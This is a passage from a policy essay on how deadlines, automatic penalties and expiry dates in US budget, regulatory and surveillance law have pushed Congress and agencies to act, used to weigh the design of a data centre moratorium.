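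The FDA was already overhauling food labels when the law passed, so the hammer was not used against a reluctant agency. An agency that disliked the law could use the same hammer to defeat it, by proposing weak rules and then letting the deadline pass. A ban like the one on burying waste is less open to this tactic, because the agency does not write the penalty.

Congress can also remove a hammer. In late October 1992, less than two weeks before the labelling deadline, it suspended the new requirements for dietary supplements for about a year, after supplement makers had campaigned against them.

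A third type of hammer withholds part of the agency's own budget. Wu notes that for 1988, Congress held back some of the money for certain Department of Transportation offices until they finished a rule. The regulated companies lose nothing under this design, so they have no new reason to want the rule.

### Deadlines with no hammer

Most statutory deadlines have no automatic penalty, and agencies miss more than half of them. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, counted 2,684 deadlines from 1995 to 2014 with usable dates and found that agencies met 47.4%. The rate was above 70% in 2000 but below 35% in 2011, when two large laws, one on health care and one on finance, were creating deadlines faster than agencies could handle them. According to Wu, Congress's auditors found that EPA had missed deadlines for 256 of 338 Clean Air Act actions.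 Bertelli and Doherty (2019) note in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that agencies never issue some required rules.

A deadline can help even when an agency misses it. Gersen and O'Connell (2008) estimated in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that deadlines shorten rulemaking by about 100 days on average, though the effect was modest at many agencies. The agencies in their data still finished an average of 386 days late, or 508 days late for significant rules. Congress tends to set deadlines for important rules, which may take longer anyway, so the true effect could be larger. Atherley notes that other researchers found deadlines can add to delay, because agencies respond by setting overoptimistic targets. Staff may also have to drop other work to meet a deadline.

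Politics probably affects the results too. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws passed between 1995 and 2014, argues that deadlines should work better when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, because the two branches then agree on the policy and want to finish it before their party loses power. A Democratic Congress that sets deadlines for President Trump's agencies in 2027 would be in a worse position and have more reason to add a hammer.

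Without a hammer, somebody usually has to sue to make a late agency act. If the law sets no deadline, a judge weighs the length of the delay against factors such as the agency's other priorities, and the agency often wins. A fixed deadline makes the plaintiff's case much easier. The judge can then order the agency to act, but in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) the Supreme Court held that courts cannot dictate the decision when the law leaves it to the agency.

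Agencies take deadlines set by courts more seriously. Atherley found that they met nearly 80% of just under 600 such deadlines. In 1993, a union and a campaign group asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to protect workers from hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical that is dangerous to inhale. They lost a lawsuit over the delay in the 1990s but won another in 2002. The resulting timetable required a proposal by October 2004 and a final rule by February 2006, and the agency met both dates.

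Part of the gap between court and statutory deadlines may come from how people choose the dates. Agencies often help negotiate court timetables, so they can avoid impossible ones. More than 500 of the court deadlines also applied to just two agencies, EPA and the Interior Department, which have long experience with these lawsuits.

### What haste costs

An agency rushing to meet a deadline may skip steps. Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines are associated with interim final rules, which agencies can put into effect before the public has commented. The harm from skipping steps is hard to measure for most regulations but easier to measure for drug approvals.

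Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees for the FDA's reviews. In return, the agency commits to deciding most applications within a set time, originally 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for the most important ones. There is no penalty default, since a drug stays off the market if the review runs late. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, which gives the FDA a strong reason to meet its targets.

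Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the results in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). After the law took effect, approvals began to bunch in the weeks just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

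Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first of these estimates is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the analysis in the same journal that summer. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Jacqueline Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may have reduced discussion late in the review.

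Drugs with awkward data could take longer to review and also cause more trouble later, whatever the deadline. The bunching after 1992 makes this less likely to be the whole explanation but does not rule it out. The studies also provide little evidence on whether the law was worthwhile overall, because faster approval helps patients waiting for a good drug.

Wu searched for federal appeals cases that dealt with both a statutory deadline and the usual test of whether a rule is reasonable, and found only two out of 103 in which the judges seemed to go easier on the agency because of the deadline. Wu proposes a reward instead of a hammer, with lighter court review for rules that come out on time. That might suit an agency that is willing but short of staff, though it would also weaken one of the checks on mistakes made in a hurry.

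### One agency and many veto players

EPA needed no coalition to replace the ban on burying untreated waste, because its administrator could sign a rule after a review by the White House budget office. Companies wanted a standard because the alternative was a ban. Environmental groups that might have preferred the ban had no vote on the rule and could only challenge it in court afterwards. On the scale from 0 to 10, a single official whose ideal policy is 6 can move policy from 10 to 6, even if a strict player prefers 10.

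Forty-one senators who support a ban can keep it in place, however much it costs the companies. Some legislators also gain from refusing a deal. During the 2009–10 fight over financial reform, Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, saw the Democrats' efforts as a chance to raise campaign money from financial firms, according to Binder and Lee.

Another difference is that EPA could not repeal the ban, but Congress could cancel a hammer it had set for itself, just as it suspended the labelling rules for supplements. Legislators who expect it to do so have less reason to compromise before the deadline. American courts do not order Congress to pass laws, although constitutional courts in some other countries set deadlines for parliaments.

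EPA's work was also easier to finish. By 1984 Congress had decided that companies must treat hazardous waste before burying it, and EPA had to work out how much treatment each waste needed. Engineers could answer much of that with test results. The moratorium bill would stop construction while Congress still had to decide questions that tests can't settle, such as how to share the gains from AI and whether a town could refuse a data centre.

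Agencies also get stuck when several people can block a rule. EPA missed a March 1985 deadline, set by the same 1984 law, for rules on tanks that hold hazardous waste, partly because the White House budget office would not clear them. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), a federal judge ruled that the budget office could not use its review to delay the rules past the deadline. The judge could remove that obstacle because Congress had set the date and the budget office had no authority to change it.

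## Debt limits, automatic cuts and government shutdowns

No court can order Congress to pass a law, so the pressure has to come from deadlines or from penalties that Congress sets for itself. Under several parts of American budget law, if Congress does nothing by a certain date, the Treasury loses its power to borrow, agencies close, taxes rise or spending falls. Each of these resembles a pause trigger, because inaction has harmful consequences that only a new law can end.

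### The debt limit

Federal law caps the total amount the Treasury can borrow. Congress decides on taxes and spending separately, so the Treasury can reach the cap while it still has bills that Congress has told it to pay. It can keep paying for a few months by shifting money between government accounts. After that, it would have to miss payments to pensioners, soldiers or perhaps the holders of government bonds, and the damage would spread quickly through financial markets.

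Congress has always acted before that happened. Patricia Kirkland, a political scientist, described the pattern in the Niskanen Center podcast *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns?* (2019). Members who could not pass ordinary spending bills could still reach a last-minute deal on the debt limit, because everyone agreed that the consequences of failure, though uncertain, would be terrible.

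A penalty like this gives an advantage to the side that seems less afraid of it. Republicans won the House in November 2010 and said they would raise the debt limit only in return for spending cuts of at least the same size. The Treasury reached the limit in May 2011 and expected to run short of cash on 2 August. President Obama signed the Budget Control Act that day. It allowed at least $2.1 trillion of extra borrowing in stages, capped the spending that Congress approves annually for ten years, and created a committee to find further savings. Three days later, the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's removed the United States' top rating, although the government had not missed a payment.

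Later stand-offs also ended in a law, but the terms varied. In October 2013 Obama refused to bargain, and Congress suspended the limit for almost nothing in return. In 2023 Joe Biden bargained with a Republican House and accepted two years of spending caps. In July 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, and raised the limit by $5 trillion in their own tax and spending law without any Democratic votes. Congress can meet this release condition by changing one number or one date, which helps explain why it always does.

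### The committee that failed

The committee created in 2011 had 12 members, three from each party in each chamber. It had until 23 November to agree on a plan, with a target of at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. Congress would then have had to vote on the plan by 23 December, with no amendments and no filibuster. The plan was therefore exempt from the 60-vote rule, one of the main obstacles in Krehbiel's model.

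If Congress had not enacted more than $1.2 trillion of savings by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts known as sequestration would start a year later to make up the difference. Half would come from defence, which mattered more to Republicans, and half from domestic programmes. This was very close to the textbook penalty default. On 21 November 2011 the congressional committee responsible for finding the savings announced that it had failed. Democrats would not cut benefits for the elderly without more new tax revenue than Republicans would accept.

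Each party turned out to prefer the automatic cuts to the other's offer. Louk and Gamage (2014), in *Preventing Government Shutdowns*, point out that the cuts gave conservatives the lower spending they had promised their voters. Democrats had shielded social programmes from the deepest cuts, and some of the most liberal members welcomed a smaller Pentagon budget. The designers had made the cuts unpleasant for both sides, but to force a deal the cuts had to be worse than a compromise, and many members did not think they were.

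The dates also weakened the threat of automatic cuts. The committee had to finish in November 2011, but no agency would lose money until January 2013, more than 13 months later. A presidential election fell in between, so members on both sides could hope for a stronger position after it.

Congress postponed the cuts by two months, and they began on 1 March 2013, taking about $85 billion from the rest of that budget year. In April the Federal Aviation Administration began sending air traffic controllers home without pay on some days, which delayed flights. Within a week Congress passed a law letting the agency move $253 million from other accounts to keep the controllers at work. Cuts to medical research, housing aid and preschool places continued. Travellers were best placed to put pressure on legislators, and once they were satisfied the remaining pressure was much weaker. During a data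 centre moratorium, pressure to pass a law might weaken in the same way if Congress exempted hospitals or the military and left everyone else waiting.

A broader deal came in December 2013, 25 months after the committee gave up. According to Louk and Gamage, it allowed $62 billion of extra spending over two years, offset by $85 billion of savings over ten. Congress made larger deals in 2015, 2018 and 2019, and together the four deals raised the caps for every year from 2014 to 2021. Congress paid for the last two mostly by borrowing. One part of the penalty survived, a 2% cut in Medicare's payments to hospitals and doctors. Congress has extended it into the 2030s, using the savings to pay for other laws.

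### Automatic cuts that worked better

Louk and Gamage are more positive about sequestration than this history might suggest, arguing that it gave both parties a known starting point for later talks. They cite its first version, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, which set falling targets for the federal deficit and ordered across-the-board cuts if Congress missed them. The first round, for 1986, cut $11.7 billion. For 1988, Congress faced cuts of about $20 billion and negotiated a budget agreement instead. For 1990, it passed a law that reduced the automatic cuts from $16.1 billion to $4.55 billion.

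By the autumn of 1990, the next automatic cuts were so large that neither party could accept them. President George H. W. Bush gave up his promise not to raise taxes, and Congress replaced the deficit targets with caps on spending. This is probably the best American case of a penalty default producing a real replacement. The cuts were only weeks away, which helped, but a short shutdown that October also added to the pressure.

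A smaller penalty may have helped Congress finish its spending bills in 2024. The 2023 debt-limit deal lowered the spending caps by about 1% if any agency was still running on stopgap money on 1 January, with the cut enforceable from 30 April. Congress finished the bills on 23 March, but members were also trying to avoid a shutdown.

The same kind of rule can have different effects at different times. *PAYGO for Punctuality* (Fowler 2016) studies "pay-as-you-go" laws, which order automatic cuts if Congress passes tax cuts or new benefits without paying for them. Under the 1990 version, the president signed the last spending bill of the year on 25 November on average, compared with 21 February under the 2010 version. In a statistical model of the budgets for 1994 to 2014, Fowler also found faster budgets under the first law and slower ones under the second. Strict limits may narrow the choices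 and make agreement easier, or they may leave too little money to satisfy everyone. The data for the second law cover only four budgets, all from years of bitter conflict, so the law itself may not explain the delay.

The 1985 law gave the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, the job of calculating the spending cuts the president had to order. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional, because an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute a law. Congress then moved the task to the White House budget office. The same reasoning would probably stop Congress from letting one of its own officers declare that a pause's release condition had been met.

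### The tax cliff of January 2013

The automatic cuts were originally due at the same time as a large tax increase. In 2010, Congress had extended the temporary tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 for two years. When they ran out at the end of 2012, income tax would rise for almost everyone who paid it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes neutral forecasts for Congress, expected this combination, known as the fiscal cliff, to cause a recession.

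Republicans wanted to keep all the tax cuts. Obama, who had just won re-election, wanted to keep them only for couples earning under $250,000. If no law passed, all the cuts would expire. That default was better for him than for them, because it would bring in more revenue than he was asking for, and he could then propose cutting taxes again for couples below that threshold.

Congress missed the deadline by less than a day. The Senate voted 89 to 8 in the early morning of 1 January 2013, and the House voted 257 to 167 that night. The law made the lower rates permanent for couples earning up to $450,000 and let the top rate rise on income above that. The delay made the vote easier for Republicans who had pledged never to raise taxes, because the higher rates were already law after midnight and they could say they were voting for a tax cut.

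The same Congress that had let the committee fail passed this law. The tax increase would have reduced nearly every household's take-home pay within weeks, whereas the automatic cuts fell on agencies and were easy to put off. Neither party wanted the full increase, and they could settle on an income threshold between their positions. A temporary payroll tax cut, which neither party fought hard to keep, did lapse, so most workers took home less from January.

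The deal also ended the pressure because it made the lower rates permanent, so Democrats could no longer raise revenue by waiting for them to expire.

### Seventeen overrides of a Medicare formula

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for the elderly, pays doctors according to a fee schedule. A 1997 law set a target for total spending on doctors, tied to the growth of the economy, and cut their fees if spending exceeded it. Fees fell by 4.8% in 2002, and doctors warned that they would stop taking Medicare patients.

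Congress overrode every cut from 2003 onwards, with 17 laws that often lasted a year or less. Most of these laws held fees steady without changing the target, so the gap grew and each new cut was bigger, eventually more than 20%. The larger cuts made the default worse but did not make a permanent solution any more likely, because everyone expected Congress to override them again. Both parties wanted to repeal the formula, but they could not agree on how to pay for it.

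Repeal became cheaper before Congress passed it. Health spending had slowed, and in early 2013 the CBO cut its estimate of the cost of freezing doctors' fees for ten years from about $245 billion to $138 billion. In April 2015 Congress replaced the formula with a new payment system, by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate, without offsetting most of the cost. As Oh's argument about temporary laws would predict, legislators had kept renewing the exemption, and the threat of the formula coming back had done little to make them replace it permanently.

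### What holdouts get from a shutdown

Most federal agencies need new money from Congress every year. If their funding runs out, they must send home any staff who are not protecting life or property. Congress never voted for this rule as a way to force agreement. Before 1980, agencies often stayed open during gaps in funding. Stanford Magazine recounts that Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti interpreted an 1884 law that year as requiring them to close.

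Congress has finished its regular spending bills on time for only four budget years under the current system (1977, 1989, 1995 and 1997), according to the Pew Research Center. It usually passes stopgap bills instead. When those fail too, often one side is withholding its votes, or a signature, to win something else.

| Shutdown | Who held out | What they wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
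| 1995–96, 26 days in two spells | House Republicans | A seven-year balanced budget on their terms | Bill Clinton offered a seven-year plan of his own, and theirs never became law |
| October 2013, 16 days | House Republicans | To block or delay Obama's health insurance law | Stricter income checks for people getting subsidies |
| January 2018, 3 days | Senate Democrats | Protection for immigrants who had arrived illegally as children | A Senate debate, in which every bill failed |
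| 2018–19, 35 days | President Trump | $5.7 billion for a border wall | $1.375 billion for fencing |
| October–November 2025, 43 days | Senate Democrats | An extension of health insurance subsidies | A Senate vote, which failed, and the reversal of recent layoffs |

In every case Congress passed a law that reopened the government, and the holdouts got little of what they wanted. Their opponents could offer a plain bill to restore funding and blame them for refusing it. Binder (2019) argues in *Three takeaways from Congress's ability to avoid a shutdown* that blame decided the outcome of the border wall dispute. Surveys showed that most people held Trump responsible, so he had to reopen the government before Democrats would bargain. The final sum for the wall was less than a Senate committee had offered before the shutdown. Trump then declared a national emergency to move other money to the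 wall without a new law.

The 2025 shutdown began on 1 October. Subsidies that made health insurance cheaper for millions of people were due to expire at the end of the year, and Democrats refused to provide the votes needed to reach 60 in the Senate unless Republicans extended them. Republicans said they would discuss it only after the government reopened. Hundreds of thousands of federal employees went without pay. About 42 million people faced delayed or reduced food aid in November, and airports cut flights because unpaid air traffic controllers stayed home. A cybersecurity law that had expired on the same day as the budget stayed lapsed.

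Seven Democrats and an independent who sits with them gave in, and the Senate passed the funding bill by 60 votes to 40 on 10 November. It funded most agencies until 30 January and a few for the full year. Republican leaders promised a vote on the subsidies. On 11 December a bill to extend them won 51 votes, nine short of the 60 needed, and the subsidies expired. In January 2026 the House passed a three-year extension after four Republicans signed a discharge petition, but Senate talks on a separate version broke down.

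Democrats withheld votes again that winter, after federal agents killed two American citizens during an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis, because they wanted limits on how the agents worked. After a brief lapse, Congress funded the other agencies, but the Department of Homeland Security ran out of money on 14 February. Its immigration agency kept operating because Republicans had already given it about $75 billion in their 2025 law. The lapse put more strain on airport security officers, who had no part in the dispute, than on the immigration agency.

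The 2025 holdouts were trying to protect people on modest incomes, and the shutdown hurt many of the same people. Harvard Kennedy School cites a CBO estimate that the 35-day shutdown cost the economy $3 billion in the long term, but the legislators who caused it bore almost none of that cost. Under a data centre moratorium, most of the direct losses would fall on technology companies. The moratorium's strongest supporters are not trying to protect those companies, so they could hold out for much longer than the 43 days of the 2025 shutdown. Construction unions would be most likely to make them settle, since union members would lose work and Democrats listen to the unions.

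### Late budgets in the states

Congress has had too few shutdowns for a statistical test of whether the threat of one speeds up agreement. The 50 states provide more evidence, because they all pass budgets but have different rules for what happens when a budget is late. Some close offices, while others continue spending at last year's levels or make certain payments automatically.

Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen (2010), in *Late Budgets*, gathered the dates on which 48 states enacted their budgets from 1988 to 2007, using newspapers, legislatures' websites and a survey of officials. They found that 23% were late, by an average of 31 days. They model budget negotiations as a war of attrition in which each party cares more about losing money compared with last year than about gaining it, so a shrinking budget should be harder to agree on than a growing one. The data mostly fit this theory. A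 rise of one percentage point in unemployment delayed the budget by about a week, while a fall had no clear effect. Divided party control delayed budgets by about two weeks. Budgets came one to two weeks sooner in election years.

States where a late budget would cause a shutdown finished their budgets two to three weeks earlier than the others. Klarner, Phillips and Muckler (2012) reached a similar conclusion from budget dates in all the states over 46 years. They argue that legislators compromise more readily when failing to agree would hurt them politically or personally, and that rules such as shutdown provisions increase that harm.

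Kirkland and Justin Phillips used a stricter design to measure the effect of divided government. For each state from 1968 to 2010, they simulated how far the vote would have had to shift to switch the state between one-party and divided control. They then compared states just on either side of that line, where the result was close to chance. Kirkland told the Niskanen Center that divided government made late budgets more likely overall, but had no such effect in states with shutdown rules.

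These results support the idea that a harsh default speeds up agreement. But the design makes only party control close to random, not the shutdown rules. States that often have late budgets may adopt gentler rules because they need them. Lassen, in *Lessons from state governments about the government shutdown*, thinks this is the more likely reason that states with softer consequences have more and longer delays. A state that has never missed its deadline can also keep a harsh rule without suffering its consequences.

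In 2009 Pennsylvania's supreme court, not its legislature, required the state to pay its workers even without a budget. The Pennsylvania Capital-Star's *Why elections mean faster state budgets in Pennsylvania* (2026) reports that Christopher Nicholas, a Republican strategist, sees this as the loss of a "big cudgel". One later impasse lasted 270 days and another, in 2025, lasted 135. But late budgets had already become more common after divided government returned in 2003, so the ruling only partly explains the delays.

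The costs moved from state employees in the capital to charities, schools and counties elsewhere. In a survey of nearly 200 community organisations, most had used up their emergency funds during the 2025 impasse, and almost half had cut staff, hours or services. Republicans also won a concession by waiting. To get the budget passed, the state left a regional programme that charges power plants for their carbon emissions.

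In 2026, with elections approaching, time pressure led Pennsylvania's lawmakers to pass a budget within two weeks of the deadline, partly by avoiding difficult subjects. Nikil Saval, a Democratic state senator, named data centre regulation as one of the missed opportunities.

### Gentler defaults and the case against them

Louk and Gamage want to remove the threat of shutdowns. If legislators missed the deadline, last year's budget would continue, perhaps adjusted by a formula for population and the state of the economy. Legislators could also agree a year in advance on a fallback budget, which might include unpopular cuts or tax rises to encourage them to replace it.

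Their main evidence comes from two states. Wisconsin continues its old budget until the legislature changes it. It has often been late, but in the years they cover it always passed a budget by 4 November, about four months into its budget year. Rhode Island has had a similar rule since 1935 and had missed its deadline only twice, by about two weeks each time. The head of Wisconsin's legislative budget office said pressure from local governments and the public had always got a budget passed. A budget adviser to Rhode Island's House said the rule did not seem to weaken legislators' incentive to pass a budget.

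Critics say a gentle default removes the reason to settle. Whoever likes last year's budget can refuse to negotiate, they argue, and spending gradually stops matching what people need. Louk and Gamage accept that a minority could block a new budget this way, but reply that it can already block any other law. They also admit that no default is neutral between the parties.

Illinois is a hard case for Louk and Gamage. From July 2015 the state went two years without a full budget after a new Republican governor clashed with a Democratic legislature, according to Governing. Court orders and standing laws kept most payments going, so the government never closed, but universities and social services lost funding and unpaid bills reached about $15 billion. Legislators, including some Republicans, overrode the governor's veto in July 2017. Illinois also had one of the devices that Louk and Gamage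 mention for encouraging early agreement, a rule that raises the votes needed from a simple majority to three-fifths once the legislature misses a spring deadline.

A gentle default probably works best when legislators want something new every year. Woon and Anderson (2012), in *Political Bargaining and the Timing of Congressional Appropriations*, found that federal spending bills from 1977 to 2009 passed sooner when they contained more money for particular districts, and later when the key players were further apart politically. AI rules offer legislators little money for their districts, so a side that liked the interim safety rules would have no annual reason to reopen them.

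The remaining option is to penalize the legislators themselves. Washington State has made it a crime since 1959 for them to miss their budget deadline, but has never enforced the law. West Virginia extends the legislative session and lets members consider only the budget. California has withheld legislators' pay for late budgets since a 2010 ballot measure, and its budgets have been on time much more often. But the measure also let legislators pass a budget by simple majority instead of two-thirds, which may have mattered more.

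In early 2013, Congress suspended the debt limit for a few months and ordered that members' pay be withheld in any chamber that did not adopt a budget plan by 15 April. Both chambers adopted plans in March, including the Senate's first in four years. The law did not require the two plans to match, the chambers never reconciled them, and the government shut down that October.

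## Expiry dates in surveillance, cybersecurity and weapons laws

Budget deadlines return every year because the money runs out. Congress can create similar pressure for any other law by adding an expiry date, known as a sunset clause. Supporters hope this will make lawmakers check whether the law works before they keep it. Congress has sometimes reviewed surveillance, cybersecurity and gun laws this way, but it has more often extended them unchanged, and a few have lapsed.

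### The Patriot Act's deadlines

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with little debate. The act gave the FBI and other agencies wider powers to watch suspects and demand records. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, was among those who insisted on an expiry date for 16 of the surveillance powers.

| Deadline | What Congress did |
|---|---|
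| 31 December 2005 | Extended the powers twice for a few weeks, then made 14 of the 16 permanent and added some checks |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended the remaining powers three times, unchanged |
| 27 May 2011 | Renewed them for four years, unchanged |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then renewed them and ended the bulk collection of phone records |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended them for three months |
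| 15 March 2020 | Let them lapse and did not revive them |

The first deadline led to a real review. In December 2005, senators from both parties blocked a renewal bill because they wanted more protection for people whose records the FBI demanded. The law that passed in March 2006 let recipients of these demands challenge them in court and ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit how the FBI used them. An audit in 2007 found serious misuse. But the same law made most of the powers permanent, so Congress no longer had to review them.

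Three powers kept an expiry date. One let agents follow a suspect from phone to phone, and another let them watch a foreigner with no known link to a terrorist group. The third, section 215, let them demand business records. Congress renewed all three four times between 2009 and 2011 without changing them. During those years, the government was using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public and many members of Congress did not know this. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, did know, but secrecy rules allowed him only to hint at it.

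Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the programme in 2013. At the next deadline, the House voted 338 to 88 to renew the powers but end the bulk collection. Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, wanted to renew them unchanged. The Senate rejected a two-month extension, the powers lapsed, and the Senate passed the House's bill the next day. McConnell could not hold out for long, because without a new law the government would have lost the powers altogether. The earlier deadlines had given reformers the same advantage, but few people knew about the programme then.

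By 2020 the case for the new phone-records programme was weak. It had cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation, and the NSA had already shut it down. The House passed a renewal in March, and in May the Senate voted 80 to 16 for its own version, with stronger protections. The two chambers only had to agree on a text, but President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto. House Republicans dropped their support, some progressive Democrats thought the bill too weak, and House leaders cancelled the vote.

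The lapse took effect gradually, because agents can still use the old powers in investigations that began before it. They can also get records in other ways, such as through grand jury subpoenas. So supporters of the powers never faced a day when something important stopped.

### The assault-weapons ban

In 1994 Congress banned making and selling 19 named models of semi-automatic gun, other semi-automatic guns with at least two military-style features, and new magazines that held more than ten rounds. The House had approved the ban by 216 votes to 214, and the law set it to expire after ten years. Of these cases, it is the closest to a pause with a backstop date, because the expiring law was a prohibition.

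The act also told the attorney general to study the ban's effect on crime (Underhill and Ayres 2022, *Sunsets Are for Suckers*). In a 2004 study for the Justice Department, Christopher Koper concluded that the effects of a renewed ban on gun violence would be "small at best", and perhaps too small to measure. One reason was that people could still sell guns and large magazines made before 1994.

In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal of the federal assault weapons ban to a bill that would have shielded gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's sponsors then opposed the amended bill, and the Senate rejected it by 90 votes to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never scheduled a vote, and the ban expired on 13 September 2004.

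The expiry date probably decided the outcome. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed a new law to end it, and a majority of senators had just voted to keep it. Because the ban had an expiry date, House leaders could let it end by doing nothing. Supporters have not been able to restore it. A new version failed in the Senate in 2013, 40 to 60, and another passed the House in 2022, 217 to 213, but never got a Senate vote.

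A backstop date would carry the same risk for supporters of a data centre moratorium. They might get a halt passed with a five-year limit, then lose it at the end of the fifth year because one hostile committee chair or speaker blocked its renewal, even if most members still wanted it.

### Section 702, which expired in June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a court order for each target. Agencies used it on hundreds of thousands of people a year. The government says that over 60% of the content of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Agencies also collect the messages of Americans who are in touch with those foreigners, and Congress has argued for years about whether officials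 should need a warrant to search for the Americans' messages.

Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain*, the 2024 renewal made 56 changes, but the House rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote of 212 to 212. Two years later, supporters and critics of the law disagreed about what the figures on those changes showed. An expiry date brings lawmakers back to a subject, but it does not give them the trusted, shared facts that Mansbridge and Martin thought negotiators need.

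In April, Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reported that the Trump administration wanted to extend the 702 surveillance law by 18 months, to October 2027, with no amendments. Congress passed only short extensions. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to temporarily lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, and Democratic support for the law collapsed. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes the collapse as temporary.

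On 11 June the House failed to pass another extension of Section 702, according to *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), an update from the privacy group EPIC. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* reported that Senate Democrats were also withholding the votes needed to reach 60, and that hard-line Republicans opposed the programme itself. The law expired the next day, for the first time since 2008.

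The surveillance continued because a transition rule in the 2008 law keeps any existing order or directive in force until its own expiry date. The court that oversees foreign surveillance had approved new yearlong certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours tighter limits on surveillance. The agencies can therefore keep collecting messages until 17 March 2027.

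Companies still have to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a legal briefing for members of Congress, explains that the court can hold a company in contempt for defying a directive, and that companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. Yahoo challenged a similar transition rule in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired, and lost. After March, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

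Even that date may not be firm. In June two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Critics would challenge such an order in court, but the request suggests that some supporters of Section 702 saw a possible way to continue its surveillance after it expired.

The transition rule was sensible because it kept a missed vote from abruptly ending a spy programme, but it also removed most of the pressure on Congress to act in June. A moratorium that let builders finish data centres they had already started would have a similar weakness, since companies could spend a year or two on those sites before the halt hurt them. The Sanders bill would stop work on those sites at once.

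The November election moved the pressure over Section 702 to December. Jim Himes of Connecticut, who supports Section 702, is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee in January. He wants the outgoing Congress to renew the law because he expects "a very different 702" to emerge from the new one, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms, and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to winning them.

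Wyden and Himes are behaving as the models of shifting power would predict, since waiting should improve Wyden's terms and worsen Himes's. The change of majority seems to matter more to them than the law's expiry did. Section 702 was still expired on 20 November.

### A cybersecurity law renewed a few months at a time

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or with each other. It had a ten-year limit and expired at the end of September 2025, when government funding also lapsed. Congress revived it in the law that ended the 43-day shutdown and has since extended it through funding laws. The latest moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

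Both parties support a long renewal. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would keep the law until 2035, and Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has two bipartisan bills to do the same. One of his bills would also have protected companies retroactively for the weeks when the law had lapsed.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked them. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants a long renewal to include an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul said he had been offering the amendment for more than two years. He also cancelled a committee session where Peters expected the law to come up.

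Paul's bargaining power comes from the expiry date. He could not easily repeal a permanent law that nearly everyone else supports, but he can block a long renewal of this one. He has not won his amendment, because Congress can keep extending the law through funding bills. These short extensions suit Congress well enough that neither side has had to give in.

The damage has been limited. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in how much they share, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share. He wants a medium-length renewal to give lawmakers time to update the law's definitions to cover AI, including distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its outputs. The repeated extensions have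 left those definitions unchanged since 2015.

In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to include a renewal through 2035 in the defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Paul will lose his committee chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate in January. Maggie Hassan, a senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsors Peters's simpler bill, so the change of chair may end a stand-off that began because of who ran the committee.

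### Expired programmes that still get money

Congress usually handles a federal programme through two kinds of law. An authorisation sets up the programme and often permits funding for a fixed number of years, and an appropriation provides the money. House rules forbid most funding for programmes without a current authorisation, but the House routinely waives this ban, and agencies can legally spend the money.

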